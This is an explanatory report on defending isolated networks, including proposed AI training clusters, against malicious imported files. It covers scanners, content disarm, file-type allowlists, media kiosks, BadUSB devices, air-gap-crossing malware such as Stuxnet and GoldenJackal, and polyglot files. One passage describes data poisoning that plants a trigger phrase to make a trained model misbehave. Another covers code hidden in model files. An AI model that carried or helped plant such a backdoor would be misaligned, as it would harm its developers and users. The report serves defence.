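# Checking files before they enter an isolated network: malware scanning, content disarm and reconstruction, and media kiosks

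## How a file can attack, and the checks it meets on the way in

An isolated environment is a computer network with no ordinary connection to outside networks, into which people bring files only by a controlled route. Armed forces, intelligence services and operators of industrial plants keep such networks, often called "air-gapped", and security specialists now propose them for training the most capable AI models. Isolation stops an attacker from reaching the machines over the internet, but it doesn't stop an attack inside a file that somebody carries in on purpose. The import route, which is the whole sequence of machines, checks and people that a file passes on its way in, is meant to stop such attacks.

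### Why an isolated environment takes in files

Almost all isolated environments need to import data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists typical uses for equipment that connects networks of different sensitivity, including moving business files into isolated systems and loading bulk data into classified networks.

An AI training cluster takes in more kinds of data than most isolated networks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the best-equipped states. The network it describes has no external connections, but its screening rule still has to cover training datasets, evaluation data, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio, video and structured data such as tables. Everything from outside must stay in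 a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes screening.

For file checks, this traffic falls into four kinds. Training and test data make up most of the volume. Documents, such as PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, come in for staff to read and also appear inside the datasets. Code includes compiled programs, third-party libraries and configuration files. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Software development fundamentals* says developers should scan all of these before storing them. Model files contain neural networks that someone else has trained.

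### How a file does harm

The most familiar danger is a file containing a program that then runs. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice as a Word document containing a macro, a small program that Word can execute. The reader enables macros, and the macro overwrites every file on the shared drive. Macros in Word and JavaScript in a PDF are examples of active content, the parts of a file that make a program do something. Many formats that look like plain documents allow active content.

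Some AI model files can also carry attacks. To share a trained model, developers "serialize" it, or pack it into one portable file. An attacker can add code to this file, and the code runs when the next user loads it. Agencies of eight countries warn about this in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. They cite 2025 research in which such files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms and the platforms' security checks did not flag them.

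A file can also do harm without containing a recognizable program. Software that opens files contains a parser, which reads a file's bytes and works out their structure. Parsers have bugs, and an exploit is input built to make a flawed program do what the attacker wants. For example, a photograph's opening bytes might declare a width of 100 pixels when the picture data that follows is for 10,000. A carelessly written viewer reserves memory for 100 pixels, copies in all the data, and overwrites whatever was next to it in memory. If the attacker has chosen the extra bytes well, the computer executes them as instructions. This can happen without anyone clicking on the file, because drawing its thumbnail can be enough to trigger the bug.

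An input is a zero-day exploit if the flaw it uses has no fix yet, because the software's maker does not know of the flaw or has not repaired it. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is for organizations whose attackers can develop or obtain such exploits and chain several together. A frontier AI laboratory belongs in that group.

A cruder attack exhausts the resources of the machine that processes the file. A decompression bomb is a small file that expands to an enormous size when a program unpacks or decodes it. For example, a ZIP archive of a few kilobytes can expand to more data than the disk can hold. The machine unpacking it then stops working, and every file queued behind it waits. Other files tie up memory or processor time instead. The attacker steals nothing this way, and the damage is limited to an outage unless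 staff respond by letting the queued files through unchecked.

Training data can also harm the model trained on it without harming any computer. In data poisoning, an attacker plants passages in a dataset that may teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. The passages are ordinary text in a well-formed file, so checks for macros and malformed bytes don't catch them. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for poisoned content too, but concede that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

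### The order of the checks

Two government manuals describe the checks in detail. Australia's Information Security Manual covers them in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), a chapter of the June 2026 edition. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) did not change the rules on checking files. New Zealand's manual, issued by the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) in November 2025, covers the checks in *Content Filtering* (2025). Its rules use either "must" or "should", and many are a "must" only for systems that hold classified information.

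Both agencies wrote these chapters for gateways, the systems that control traffic between networks. The Australian rules for files carried in by hand are much shorter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) calls for scanning files for malicious and active content, quarantining any that fail, and logging every transfer. GCSB's *Data Transfers* (2025) adds format checks and a search for unexpected attachments or embedded objects, but only for classified systems. A USB stick can hold any file that a network can deliver, so anyone importing files on removable drives would do better to apply the gateway rules as well.

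Neither agency prescribes a strict order. Britain's NCSC, as Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarizes it, treats the checks as a pipeline that builds confidence in the data as they move along. A workable order follows from what each check needs in order to do its job:

1. Receive the drive or download on a separate machine, record it, and verify any signature or checksum.
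2. Establish what type each file is, and refuse every type that is not on the allowlist.
3. Decrypt and unpack, sending each file found inside back to step 2.
4. Scan with several antivirus engines, and run programs in a sandbox.
5. Rebuild the file, or convert it to a simpler format.
6. Copy the result into the isolated environment and log the transfer.

Staff usually receive files at a media kiosk, a dedicated station where they check drives and discs before the files may go further. One check compares a file's checksum, a short value computed from all its bytes, with the supplier's. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier published it, but as NCSC New Zealand points out, it doesn't rule out tampering before publication. This check has to happen before the file is rebuilt, because rebuilding changes its bytes and therefore its checksum.

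An allowlist specifies which file types are permitted, and the import route refuses everything else. GCSB reasons that a short list leaves an attacker fewer vulnerabilities to exploit because it admits fewer file types. Enforcing the list takes several tests of increasing depth. A file's extension (.pdf, .jpg) shows only its purported type. The header, the file's opening bytes, gives better evidence of the real type. A format check goes further and tests the file against the format's specification, such as whether number fields contain only numbers and whether lengths stay within bounds. This could catch the photograph with the false width, but it would pass the invoice with the macro, since a macro is a legitimate part of a Word file. Header checks also have trouble with polyglot files, which are valid in two or more formats at once.

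The later checks depend on unpacking, though it detects little by itself. A scanner that examines only the container can miss malicious code inside an encrypted file or an archive, so both agencies call for decrypting and unpacking such files and running the same checks on the contents as on any other file. Both also advise limiting the resources that unpacking may use. When an archive exceeds those limits, the New Zealand procedure is to end the inspection, block the content and alert an administrator.

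The next check is multi-engine scanning, which runs several antivirus products on each file and combines their verdicts. Antivirus engines are good at detecting known malicious files and close variants of them, but they do poorly on new ones, such as zero-day exploits. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up, where antivirus software may not look. Engines also produce false positives, which are harmless files reported as malicious.

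The two countries treat programs differently. New Zealand's GCSB tells agencies to block all executables and active content, as a "must" for classified systems and a "should" for the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate has gateways run each imported executable in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and watch for suspicious behavior such as network traffic, changed files or altered system settings. An AI developer who imports software libraries every week could follow the New Zealand rule only by relying heavily on the exceptions process that the same chapter recommends. The Australian approach lets code in, but a sandbox reveals only what the program does during the test, so malware that waits a week before acting will look clean.

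Both manuals also list searches for keywords, protective markings and leftover metadata. These are mostly meant to stop secrets from leaking, and matter less for imports. Both also list manual inspection, mainly for images and multimedia, where an automated check may miss something.

### Blocking and quarantine

A file can be rejected at any of these steps. Under the Australian rules, gateways block files that the checks identify as malicious and files that the checks cannot inspect. Without the second rule, an attacker could get malware past a scanner by putting it in a password-protected archive. The rule also blocks many harmless files, such as a damaged download or an encrypted dataset whose supplier forgot to send the key. Under New Zealand's weaker version of this rule, agencies "should" block files that they cannot inspect and raise an alert.

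Suspicious files go into quarantine, which generally means holding a file that failed or could not complete a check until someone decides what to do with it. What counts as suspicious depends on what normally passes through. The Australian Signals Directorate gives active content as an example of suspicious material, but a macro that is unusual in a records office may be routine in a finance department. In New Zealand, a trusted source other than the originator must approve the release on every system, classified or not, so a researcher cannot clear a dataset that he or she brought in.

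The volume of AI data also makes human review difficult. If one harmless file in a thousand sets off an alarm, a dataset of a billion files puts a million of them into quarantine. Thiergart and colleagues allow for this by letting reviewers examine either everything in quarantine or a sample large enough to show whether the detection works. New Zealand's rule, by contrast, requires somebody to review and approve all suspicious data before they enter.

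### Detection and transformation

Type checks, antivirus scans and sandboxes all work by detection. They look for signs that a file is bad, block it if they find any, and otherwise let the original through unchanged. Transformation instead extracts the content of every file, good or bad, and lets only a new file made from that content into the network.

Content conversion is the most basic version. It turns a file into another format, usually a simpler one. Both manuals give the same examples, including converting Word documents to PDFs, spreadsheets to comma-separated values, and PDFs to plain text. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) extracts the wanted content from a file and builds a new file from it, whether or not the original looked malicious. Neither chapter uses that name, though it is common among vendors and researchers. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024),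 for example, describes a CDR tool that rebuilds images to remove anything hidden around the picture.

Content sanitization removes risky parts of a file while keeping its format and the rest of its content. It falls between the two approaches because it changes the file but leaves in any risky part the tool fails to recognize. GCSB rates sanitization as less secure than conversion and recommends it where conversion is not appropriate. The Australian rules call for both, though they state that some file types do not benefit from conversion.

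The case for transformation is strongest against a new exploit, because a scanner has no known pattern to match. A tool that decodes the photograph into pixels and writes a fresh image from them will produce a header that agrees with its data and leave out the attacker's surplus bytes. This works only if the tool's own parser can read the original safely, so the risk of opening the file remains, but on a machine outside the isolated environment. GCSB says only that conversion "often" removes the exploit or disrupts it enough to make it ineffective. Active content is easier to remove, since plain text cannot contain a macro. Transformation does not help against resource exhaustion, because the converter has to unpack or decode the file like any other program and needs the same limits on memory, disk and time.

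Transformation can also remove things users need, and for an AI cluster the loss varies greatly with the kind of file. A report that staff only want to read loses little as plain text. A spreadsheet converted to comma-separated values loses its formulas. NCSC New Zealand recommends converting model files to formats that hold only weights and no executable code, which rarely has significant downsides. A compiled library is harder to transform because the developer needs its executable code, and a tool that removed it would leave nothing worth importing. Poisoned training text poses a similar problem because the harmful passage is part of the content, so a faithful conversion will preserve it word for word.

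## Receiving drives and discs at a media kiosk

### The station

A media kiosk is a computer in a locked case, usually with a touchscreen, used only to check files. The front has USB ports, a card reader and a disc drive for incoming media, and a separate port for the clean drive that will carry approved files onward. The software assigns each port a role, so a visitor who puts an unchecked drive in the outgoing port gets an error. Spare ports and the network socket are behind a locked panel.

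The kiosk's operating system runs only the checking program, and an allowlist blocks all others. Users get no desktop, file browser or login prompt. Staff also have to switch off autorun, which starts a program from a drive as soon as somebody inserts it. They have to switch off the file browser's icons and previews too, because drawing them means parsing files before the kiosk has checked them.

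The kiosk stands outside the isolated environment, and no ordinary network cable connects the two. Approved files cross on the clean drive or, in larger installations, over a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Connecting the kiosk to the office network would make updates easier, but it would also give an intruder on that network a way to tamper with approved files. A reasonable compromise is to connect the kiosk only to a single update server.

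The kiosk returns to a known state between users. The simplest way is to start it from a read-only copy of the operating system every time, keep working files on a scratch disk, and erase that disk when the session ends. The restart then removes malware that infected the kiosk during the session. It doesn't replace the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, so malware that reached the firmware can remain.

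### USB devices that pose as keyboards

A USB stick contains a small computer, a controller chip that runs its own firmware and sits between the socket and the memory that holds the files. When someone plugs the stick in, the controller reports a device class, such as storage, keyboard or network adapter, and the computer loads a matching driver. The USB protocol does not ensure that this report is true. OffSeq's *BadUSB Attack Explained* traces BadUSB, the attack that exploits this weakness, to the 2014 Black Hat security conference and describes a version built from an Arduino UNO, a hobbyist circuit board.

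In this attack the device reports that it is a keyboard, and the computer accepts its keystrokes as if a person were typing. Within seconds the device can open a command window, type an instruction that creates and runs a program, and close the window.

Scanning a USB stick's files doesn't reveal malicious code in its controller's firmware, which the computer normally can't read. The computer can access the storage only through the controller, so the firmware determines what data the computer receives. A stick that holds only harmless PDFs can still present itself to the computer as a keyboard. The firmware could also return a clean file on the first read and a malicious one on the second, so a kiosk should copy each file once to its own disk, check that copy, and pass on the same copy.

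The kiosk can restrict its incoming ports to storage devices and disconnect anything that reports itself as a keyboard, a network adapter or a combination of functions. This stops a crude BadUSB device, but not one that behaves as storage at the kiosk and later acts as a keyboard on a different machine. Never letting the visitor's device past the kiosk is more reliable. Discs avoid the problem because they have no controller, and for small imports a write-once disc is safer than a USB stick.

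A device that truthfully identifies itself as storage can also attack the kiosk. *usb2shell* (Z3r0n37 and Alberto247, November 30, 2026) describes such an attack on Linux 6.5 and later. While Linux scans a newly connected storage device, a flaw lets the device read up to 64 bytes of kernel memory and overwrite a single byte. The two researchers, from the Italian security company Drivesec, used this to take full control of a standard Debian system. In their demonstration, the first two attempts failed without crashing the machine, and the third succeeded.

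All of this happens before the disk is available to any program, so an antivirus engine can't scan it in time. The Linux developers committed a fix in September, and a kiosk that hasn't been updated since then may still be vulnerable. For machines that can't update yet, Z3r0n37 and Alberto247 suggest USB allowlisting, which stops Linux from scanning unauthorized devices, but this is of limited use at a kiosk that has to accept drives from strangers.

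### One session, from arrival to import

Suppose a supplier's engineer arrives with a USB stick holding a software update and a folder of test images. An attendant starts the transfer log by recording the engineer, the employee who asked for the files, and the make and serial number of the stick. The Australian Signals Directorate wants such a log to show who authorized the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how.

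The engineer plugs the stick into an incoming port, and the kiosk confirms that the stick reports itself only as storage. The kiosk then reads it through a write-blocker, hardware that passes on read commands and refuses write commands. The write-blocker prevents an infected kiosk from putting anything on the supplier's stick and keeps the original unchanged in case somebody has to investigate it, but it does little to protect the kiosk.

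Next the kiosk copies the files to its scratch disk and computes a hash of each, a checksum designed so that an attacker can't feasibly make a different file with the same value. It compares the hashes with the supplier's list. The supplier has to send the list separately, for example in a signed email, because anyone who can alter the files on the stick can also alter a list stored beside them. The comparison shows which files have changed, which are missing, and which the supplier never listed, such as a worm that copied itself onto the stick on the way.

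The kiosk then checks the files' type and contents, scans them for known malware, and rebuilds or converts them where it can. It writes the resulting files to a freshly formatted drive that belongs to the organization. It should copy individual files rather than an image of the whole stick, so that hidden partitions, the boot record and deleted data are not copied. Because rebuilding changes some of the hashes, the kiosk makes a new list for the files it has written and signs it with its own cryptographic key.

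If two of the images fail, the kiosk quarantines them on storage that never connects to the clean drive, and the engineer leaves with the original stick and a receipt listing the failed files. The kiosk logs the result for each file, along with the version of every engine and the date of its signatures. Under the Australian rules, staff verify part of the log at least monthly, or all of it for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. An unusual pattern, such as one employee importing archives every Friday evening, may be visible only in the log.

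An employee then carries the clean drive to a receiving machine inside the isolated environment, the only one there with a working USB port. That machine checks the drive's serial number against the organization's inventory, verifies the kiosk's signature, recomputes the hashes and refuses any file that isn't on the signed list. The serial number is weak evidence because the drive's controller reports it and an attacker can copy one. The signature is much harder to forge, but it proves only that the files came through the kiosk, and a compromised kiosk would sign malware too.

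### What NIST and NERC ask for

Most of these steps have some support in official guidance. *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (SP 1334, 2025) is a two-page guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run industrial equipment, many of them on isolated networks.

The guide tells organizations to buy and manage their own media and to treat devices from any other source as untrusted. It says they should ban portable media except when its use is expressly authorized for specific people and purposes. They should lock up approved drives, keep an inventory of them and label them. The labels may show who can use each drive, on which system and for what purpose. Logs should record the user, the system, the drive's serial number and the time.

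On the technical side, NIST asks for:

- scans before and after use, with up-to-date malware detection
- closed ports, whether by software settings or by locks and epoxy
- allowlists for devices or for the programs that may run
- write protection when staff only need to read the files
- autorun switched off, and alerts when someone inserts a drive or transfers data
- reformatting before a drive moves to different equipment or a different environment
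- encryption of the stored data, and hash checks when files travel between organizations

Some industrial equipment can't run antivirus software, so the guide has staff scan the media on an approved alternate device, in effect a kiosk. The guide doesn't discuss devices that imitate keyboards, and it doesn't call for rebuilding files or moving them to a fresh drive.

Unlike NIST's guide, which is advisory, the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind the companies that run the continent's power grid. NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires these companies to authorize, individually or by group, who may use removable media and where. They must also use "method(s) to detect malicious code on Removable Media prior to connecting" and mitigate "the threat of detected malicious code". These requirements cover the systems that matter most to the grid, which NERC rates as high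 or medium impact. *CIP-010-5* takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Until then, companies follow the previous version, in force since October 2022.

The wording leaves the method open. A company could comply by scanning a stick with one antivirus product on a spare laptop and then plugging it into a control system. A stick that later starts acting as a keyboard would pass that scan. Another part of the standard is stricter about software. Before installing an update on covered systems, the company must verify who supplied it and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier offers a way to do so. In the session above, the separate hash list is used to check for alterations.

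### Malware that crossed air gaps

In most known attacks, refusing unexpected file types and switching to a different drive would have done more to stop the attack than the antivirus scan. That judgment is made in hindsight, and attackers who knew about the kiosk would have looked for another way in, such as an exploit inside a permitted format.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread partly on USB sticks, using Windows shortcut files that ran its code as soon as the file browser displayed their icons. The flaw had no fix at the time, and antivirus products had no signature for the worm. An allowlist that excluded shortcuts and program files would have stopped this version at the kiosk. But a Windows kiosk that displayed the stick's contents in an ordinary file browser would itself have been infected. Stuxnet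 also hid in project folders for Siemens engineering software, and a plant that regularly imported such folders might have let them through the kiosk.

The GoldenJackal group targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government organization in the European Union between 2022 and 2024. In 2024 the security company ESET reconstructed the embassy attack, though it could not determine how the group first got in. A worm on an infected office PC copied itself to every USB drive plugged into it. The worm probably hid the most recently changed folder on the drive and used its name and icon, so that someone on the isolated network would double-click it. Checking the file's header would have shown that it was a program, not a folder.

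After that first click, a component that ESET calls GoldenDealer ran on both sides of the air gap. It used the drive to carry details of the isolated PC out and new programs in, and it ran those programs without another click. The programs were stored in a hidden folder, inside an encrypted file that a scanner would have had trouble reading. An allowlist could have refused that file as an unknown type, and copying only the listed files to a clean drive would have left it behind.

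GoldenDealer also marked each drive by changing one letter in its boot record on the connected PC and another on the isolated PC. It loaded these programs only onto drives with both marks, so a drive that never returned from the isolated PC would have carried none of them.

A more recent case is Ruby Jumper, a campaign by the North Korean group APT37 that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how one of the campaign's tools hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. Clicking a shortcut starts a genuine interpreter for the Ruby programming language, renamed usbspeed.exe, which then loads a malicious script. An antivirus engine might not flag the interpreter because it is legitimate software. The kiosk's type check would reject both the shortcuts and the interpreter,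 and neither would be on the supplier's hash list.

A second Ruby Jumper tool turns the drive into a two-way channel by putting commands and stolen data in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows Recycle Bin. Import checks address only the incoming commands, so NIST's advice to scan drives after use and reformat them between environments is important for stopping stolen data from leaving. Keeping clean drives inside the isolated network permanently, or destroying them, is safer still.

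Approved drives have carried attacks too. *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016) describes ProjectSauron, which used USB drives that looked like approved devices but had several hundred megabytes of storage that Windows couldn't see. They worked even on computers with software that blocked unknown drives, so a check of serial numbers would probably have passed them. The TetrisPhantom campaign used "secure" USB drives, which are sold to protect confidential data. *TetrisPhantom* (Shabab, 2023) reports that the attackers gathered very specific details about the drives their target used, then tampered with a program called UTetris.exe. NIST's guide recommends buying drives with hardware encryption, which protects the data if someone loses the drive but doesn't make the programs on it safe.

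### CIRCLean and commercial kiosks

The best-documented open-source station is CIRCLean, from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. The user plugs the untrusted USB stick into one port and an empty one into another, connects the power, and waits for the light to stop blinking. The operating system is read-only, and nobody can log in. The device shuts down after each run, so every session begins from the same state.

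CIRCLean has no antivirus engine. CIRCL (2014) argued that antivirus products caught at most 60% of common malware and almost nothing in a targeted attack. The original design therefore treated every file as potentially malicious and processed all documents of the same type in the same way. It converted PDFs to HTML, the format of web pages, and Office documents to PDF and then to HTML.

Later versions are weaker in this respect. The project page still describes automatic conversion into a disarmed format, but the instructions CIRCL publishes with the code list different rules. The device now copies PDFs and Office documents, and labels them dangerous if it finds malicious content in the PDF or can't parse the Office file. A PDF with an unknown exploit would arrive intact and unlabeled. The device also copies programs, adding "DANGEROUS" to their names. It copies binary files of unrecognized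 types as they are, which would probably include many files of AI model weights.

CIRCLean is also out of date. Its latest release dates from January 2020, and as of April 2025 nobody had changed the code since May 2023. The 2020 image is too old to contain the Linux flaw behind usb2shell, but it lacks years of fixes for other flaws. An attacker who controls the device also controls what it writes to the clean stick, so CIRCL is too optimistic when it says that in the worst case only the CIRCLean itself would be compromised, and not the computer that reads the stick.

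A commercial kiosk typically adds several antivirus engines, CDR, user accounts, central logs and a supplier who delivers updates. The American company OPSWAT, which sells such kiosks, says its removable-media products help customers comply with NIST guidance, NERC's rules and other standards. Compliance is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show how many attacks the products stop, and NERC's removable-media rule requires very little. The buyer also has to trust much more closed software than a Raspberry Pi runs.

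A journalist with a USB stick from an unknown source is still much better off using CIRCLean than plugging the stick into a laptop. Someone building an import route for an AI cluster could copy its fixed ports, read-only system and forced shutdown, but would need current software and real file conversion.

### How kiosks fail

Outdated malware signatures are the most common failure. Someone has to bring updates to a kiosk that has no network connection, and during a few busy months nobody may do it. The kiosk should stop accepting media once its signatures pass a set age, because people soon stop noticing a warning on the screen.

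Even up-to-date signatures do not cover all malware. *Microsoft finds USB worm that steals cryptocurrency through clipboard hijacking and Tor* (Constantin, 2026), published in June 2026, describes a worm that had been active since February. In the months between, a kiosk updated daily may have had no signature for it. Old worms also return with new payloads. Police seized the Retadup worm's infrastructure in 2019, but according to Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026), it is now spreading a new version of another malicious program.

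Users can also bypass the kiosk. US Air Force pilots planned missions in Afghanistan with infected USB drives, according to a story from The Register reposted by LampLighter (2026) in *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the 2008 infection of US military networks by the Agent.BTZ worm to a trip to a nearby stall for flash drives. In his headline, he calls the aftermath fourteen months of disgrace for the Pentagon.

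A kiosk can't check a drive that bypasses it, but closed ports and the signature check inside the network block such drives. Speed also matters, because a CIRCLean run can take 30 to 60 minutes, and people with a deadline will look for a shortcut if the official route takes an hour. Comparing the kiosk's log with the record of drives inserted inside the network would reveal anyone who bypassed the kiosk.

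The worst failure is a kiosk that spreads infection, because every incoming drive passes through it and the machines inside the network accept what it writes. If malware like GoldenDealer got onto the kiosk and survived the restart, it could copy itself to each clean drive. The write-blocker protects visitors' drives, but the outgoing port has to allow writing. One precaution is to check a sample of clean drives on a separate computer, with different software, for anything the signed list doesn't account for.

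### How much one station can handle

A kiosk that reads 100 megabytes per second can read a 64-gigabyte stick in about eleven minutes, which is fast enough for documents and software updates. But the same kiosk would need about 116 days of continuous running to read a petabyte (10<sup>15</sup> bytes) of training data once, or about sixteen months if attendants staff it for eight hours on working days. Finishing in a week would take seventeen kiosks running day and night.

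Those figures assume that the checks and the writing keep pace with the reading. If the station reads everything first and then writes it at the same speed, the time doubles. Faster hardware, running at one gigabyte per second, would get through the petabyte in under twelve days. But small files make the checks harder to speed up than the copying. If files average 100 kilobytes, a petabyte holds ten billion of them, and even the slower station would have to finish checking a thousand every second.

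## Choosing the permitted file types and finding out what a file is

The allowlist largely determines what an attacker can try, so choosing it should take more thought than listing familiar file extensions. The kiosk also needs a way to identify a file's actual type, regardless of its name.

### Drawing up an allowlist

New Zealand's GCSB tells agencies to base the list of permitted file types on business requirements and a security risk assessment. Its example is an email filter that admits only Microsoft Office documents and PDFs. An AI cluster needs more types than that, but its operators can start the same way, by asking each team what it will import and which program will open it. A team that asks for "images" may need only photographs for one dataset, in which case PNG and JPEG are enough and the operators don't have to allow SVG, an image format that can contain JavaScript.

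For each remaining file type, the list should name the parser that will open it inside the isolated environment, because an exploit would work through flaws in that parser. It should also record whether the format allows active content, and whether the import route can rebuild the file or only check its format and pass on the original. Neither rebuilding nor format checking helps much with programs, because a valid program may still be malicious.

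A list for a group that trains a language model, uses some image data and reads research papers might look like this:

| File type | What opens it inside | Active content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Training software, text editor | None, unless someone runs it as a script | Validate the character encoding |
| JSON Lines (one record per line) | JSON parser | None | Validate against a schema |
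| CSV | Data library or spreadsheet | Formulas, if a spreadsheet opens it | Rebuild |
| Parquet (compressed tables) | Data library | None by design | Rebuild by rewriting the table |
| PNG, JPEG | Image decoder | None, but there is room for a second file | Rebuild from the pixels |
| PDF | PDF viewer | JavaScript, attachments | Rebuild, or convert to text |
| Word (.docx) | Word processor | Embedded objects, links to outside templates | Rebuild, or convert to PDF |
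| Safetensors (model weights) | Safetensors library | None | Validate |
| Pickle (model checkpoints) | Python | The file is itself a program | Neither: convert to safetensors outside, or refuse |
| Source code | Compiler or interpreter | All of it | Neither: review it |
| Compiled library | Operating system | All of it | Neither: verify its origin and run it in a sandbox |

How a file should be treated often depends on which program will parse it. A CSV file is harmless to a data library but risky in a spreadsheet program, which may treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula. The list of permitted file types could therefore allow CSV for datasets and refuse it for staff documents. If staff know which program parses each import, they can also tell at once which imports to suspend when a vulnerability is announced, until there is a fix.

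An entry on the list of permitted file types can be much narrower than a file extension. "PDF" might become "PDF without encryption, up to 100 megabytes, for the document library". For structured data, it can also specify the contents. GCSB recommends checking XML documents against a strictly defined schema, which is a formal description of which fields may appear and what they may contain. The same works for JSON. A schema could require every record to have a text, a source and a date, and permit nothing else.

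Someone will eventually need a file type that isn't on the allowlist. It is better to approve that one file through an exceptions process than to add the type, because allowlists tend to grow and people rarely remove an entry when a project ends.

### Extensions, opening bytes and classifiers

A file's extension is the weakest evidence of its type, since anyone can rename a file. Most binary formats start with "magic bytes", such as the same eight bytes in every PNG and the letters MZ in every Windows program. Checking these bytes is useful for refusing programs, because a Windows program can't run without the MZ. It is less useful for accepting files, because an attacker can put the PNG bytes in front of anything. Text formats such as Python and CSV have no magic bytes, so tools have to guess their type from typical words and punctuation.

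*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues at Google, 2024) tested how well tools identify file types on 1.2 million files of 113 types. It measured this with the F1 score, which for PDFs, for example, combines the share of files labelled as PDFs that really are PDFs with the share of all PDFs that the tool finds. The standard Unix tool, "file", scored 96% on the binary types it supports but 68% on text types. It scored 1% on PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Spaces around an equals sign made it label a line of JavaScript as plain text.

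Google's Magika is a small neural network trained on 24 million files. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and returns the most probable type, or a generic "text" or "unknown" when its confidence is too low. Its average F1 was 99%, with lower scores for HTML (94%), Markdown (92%) and plain text (84%). Its accuracy was about 99.2%, so it would mislabel about 80 of every 10,000 files in a batch with equal numbers of every type. Version 1.0 recognizes more than 200 types, including PyTorch models and Parquet tables. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), it processes nearly 1,000 files per second on a laptop.

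Magika did less well in a test outside Google. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), of the security company CrowdStrike, ran Magika 1.0.1 on source code and other text files in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*. Magika's average F1 was 91%, against 98% for their own model, Labeler, which took about a quarter of the time per file. Magika scored 97% on Python but 84% on CSV, 63% on HTML and 31% on plain text. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because Labeler was trained on the same collections that supplied the test files. Some of the ".txt" files also contained code or configuration commands, so "text" wasn't always clearly the right answer. Labeler did worst on plain text too, at 79%.

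None of these figures covers deliberate attacks. Fratantonio and colleagues took samples from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but excluded every file that an antivirus engine had flagged. They concede that an attacker could study the published model and alter a file until it is mislabelled. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so an attacker could hide content in the rest of a ten-megabyte file.

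A sensible rule for a kiosk is to quarantine any file whose extension, magic bytes and classifier label disagree. For text files, the label matters less than how programs on the isolated network handle the file. JavaScript saved as training text will not run as long as every program there treats it as text.

### What counts as a valid file

Full validation against the format's specification is the strongest of these tests, because a file that only starts like a PNG will fail when the validator reaches a block with an impossible length. But the validator has to be a complete parser, with the usual risk of bugs, and for a complicated format there may be no agreement on whether a file is valid.

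DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran into this problem with PDFs in SafeDocs, its program on safer document formats. Its testers collected 9,000 PDFs from the internet and about 1,000 for a "dangerous" set, and checked each one by hand against the PDF standard. They rejected 1,794 of the internet files, about one in five, according to *Looking for Non-Compliant Documents Using Error Messages from Multiple Parsers* (Robinson, 2020). They also judged about half of the dangerous set valid.

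Robinson ran the files through 22 tools, some of them different modes of the same software, and sorted the resulting error messages into 955 kinds. Four separate PDF packages together produced seven error messages for one file that the testers had judged valid. An import route that used any of those four as its validator might have refused a good file, while a less strict parser might have let a bad one through.

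Robinson looked at the whole pattern of messages each file triggers. For each message, he estimated how often it occurs among the internet files and how often among the dangerous ones. Suppose a message appears for 2% of the internet files and 20% of the dangerous files. A file's suspicion score is multiplied by 10 if it triggers the message, and by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, if it doesn't. After all 955 messages, a score above 1 means that the file behaves more like the dangerous set. The calculation treats the messages as independent, which they aren't, and Robinson accepts that this makes the test less sensitive. He found the test surprisingly effective on ordinary files, but concluded that statistics alone would probably not be enough for files that test the limits of the format, which are the files an attacker would send.

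Strict validation would refuse about a fifth of ordinary PDFs, but lenient validation admits files that different programs read in different ways. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that Dan-Sabin Popescu demonstrated in 2012. The victim signs a PDF that authorizes a bank transfer, but the same file is also a valid TIFF image showing a much larger amount. The attacker changes only the file's extension, and the bank's computer opens the image. The digital signature still verifies, and a checksum would still match, because the bytes are the same. Rebuilding the file would remove the ambiguity but also break the signature.

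### Polyglot files

Popescu's file is a polyglot. Such files are possible partly because programs start reading different formats in different places. A JPEG viewer reads from the start of the file and stops at the end of the picture, while a ZIP program looks for a directory at the end of the file and works back from there. If an attacker appends a ZIP archive to a JPEG, each program finds a valid file and ignores the rest. Attackers can also put the second file in a comment field or in unused padding. HTAs, which are small Windows applications written in HTML, are especially easy to hide because the program that runs them skips anything it can't parse.

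Polyglots defeat scanners that first decide what type a file is and then look only for malware of that type. Koch and colleagues, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cite two earlier tests. In 2012 Suman Jana and Vitaly Shmatikov got polyglots past 20 of 36 malware detectors. In 2020 Robert Bridges and colleagues gave four commercial products 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs (JAR files), and all four missed every one. The Oak Ridge team suspects that the products recognized the files only as JPEGs, but can't prove it.

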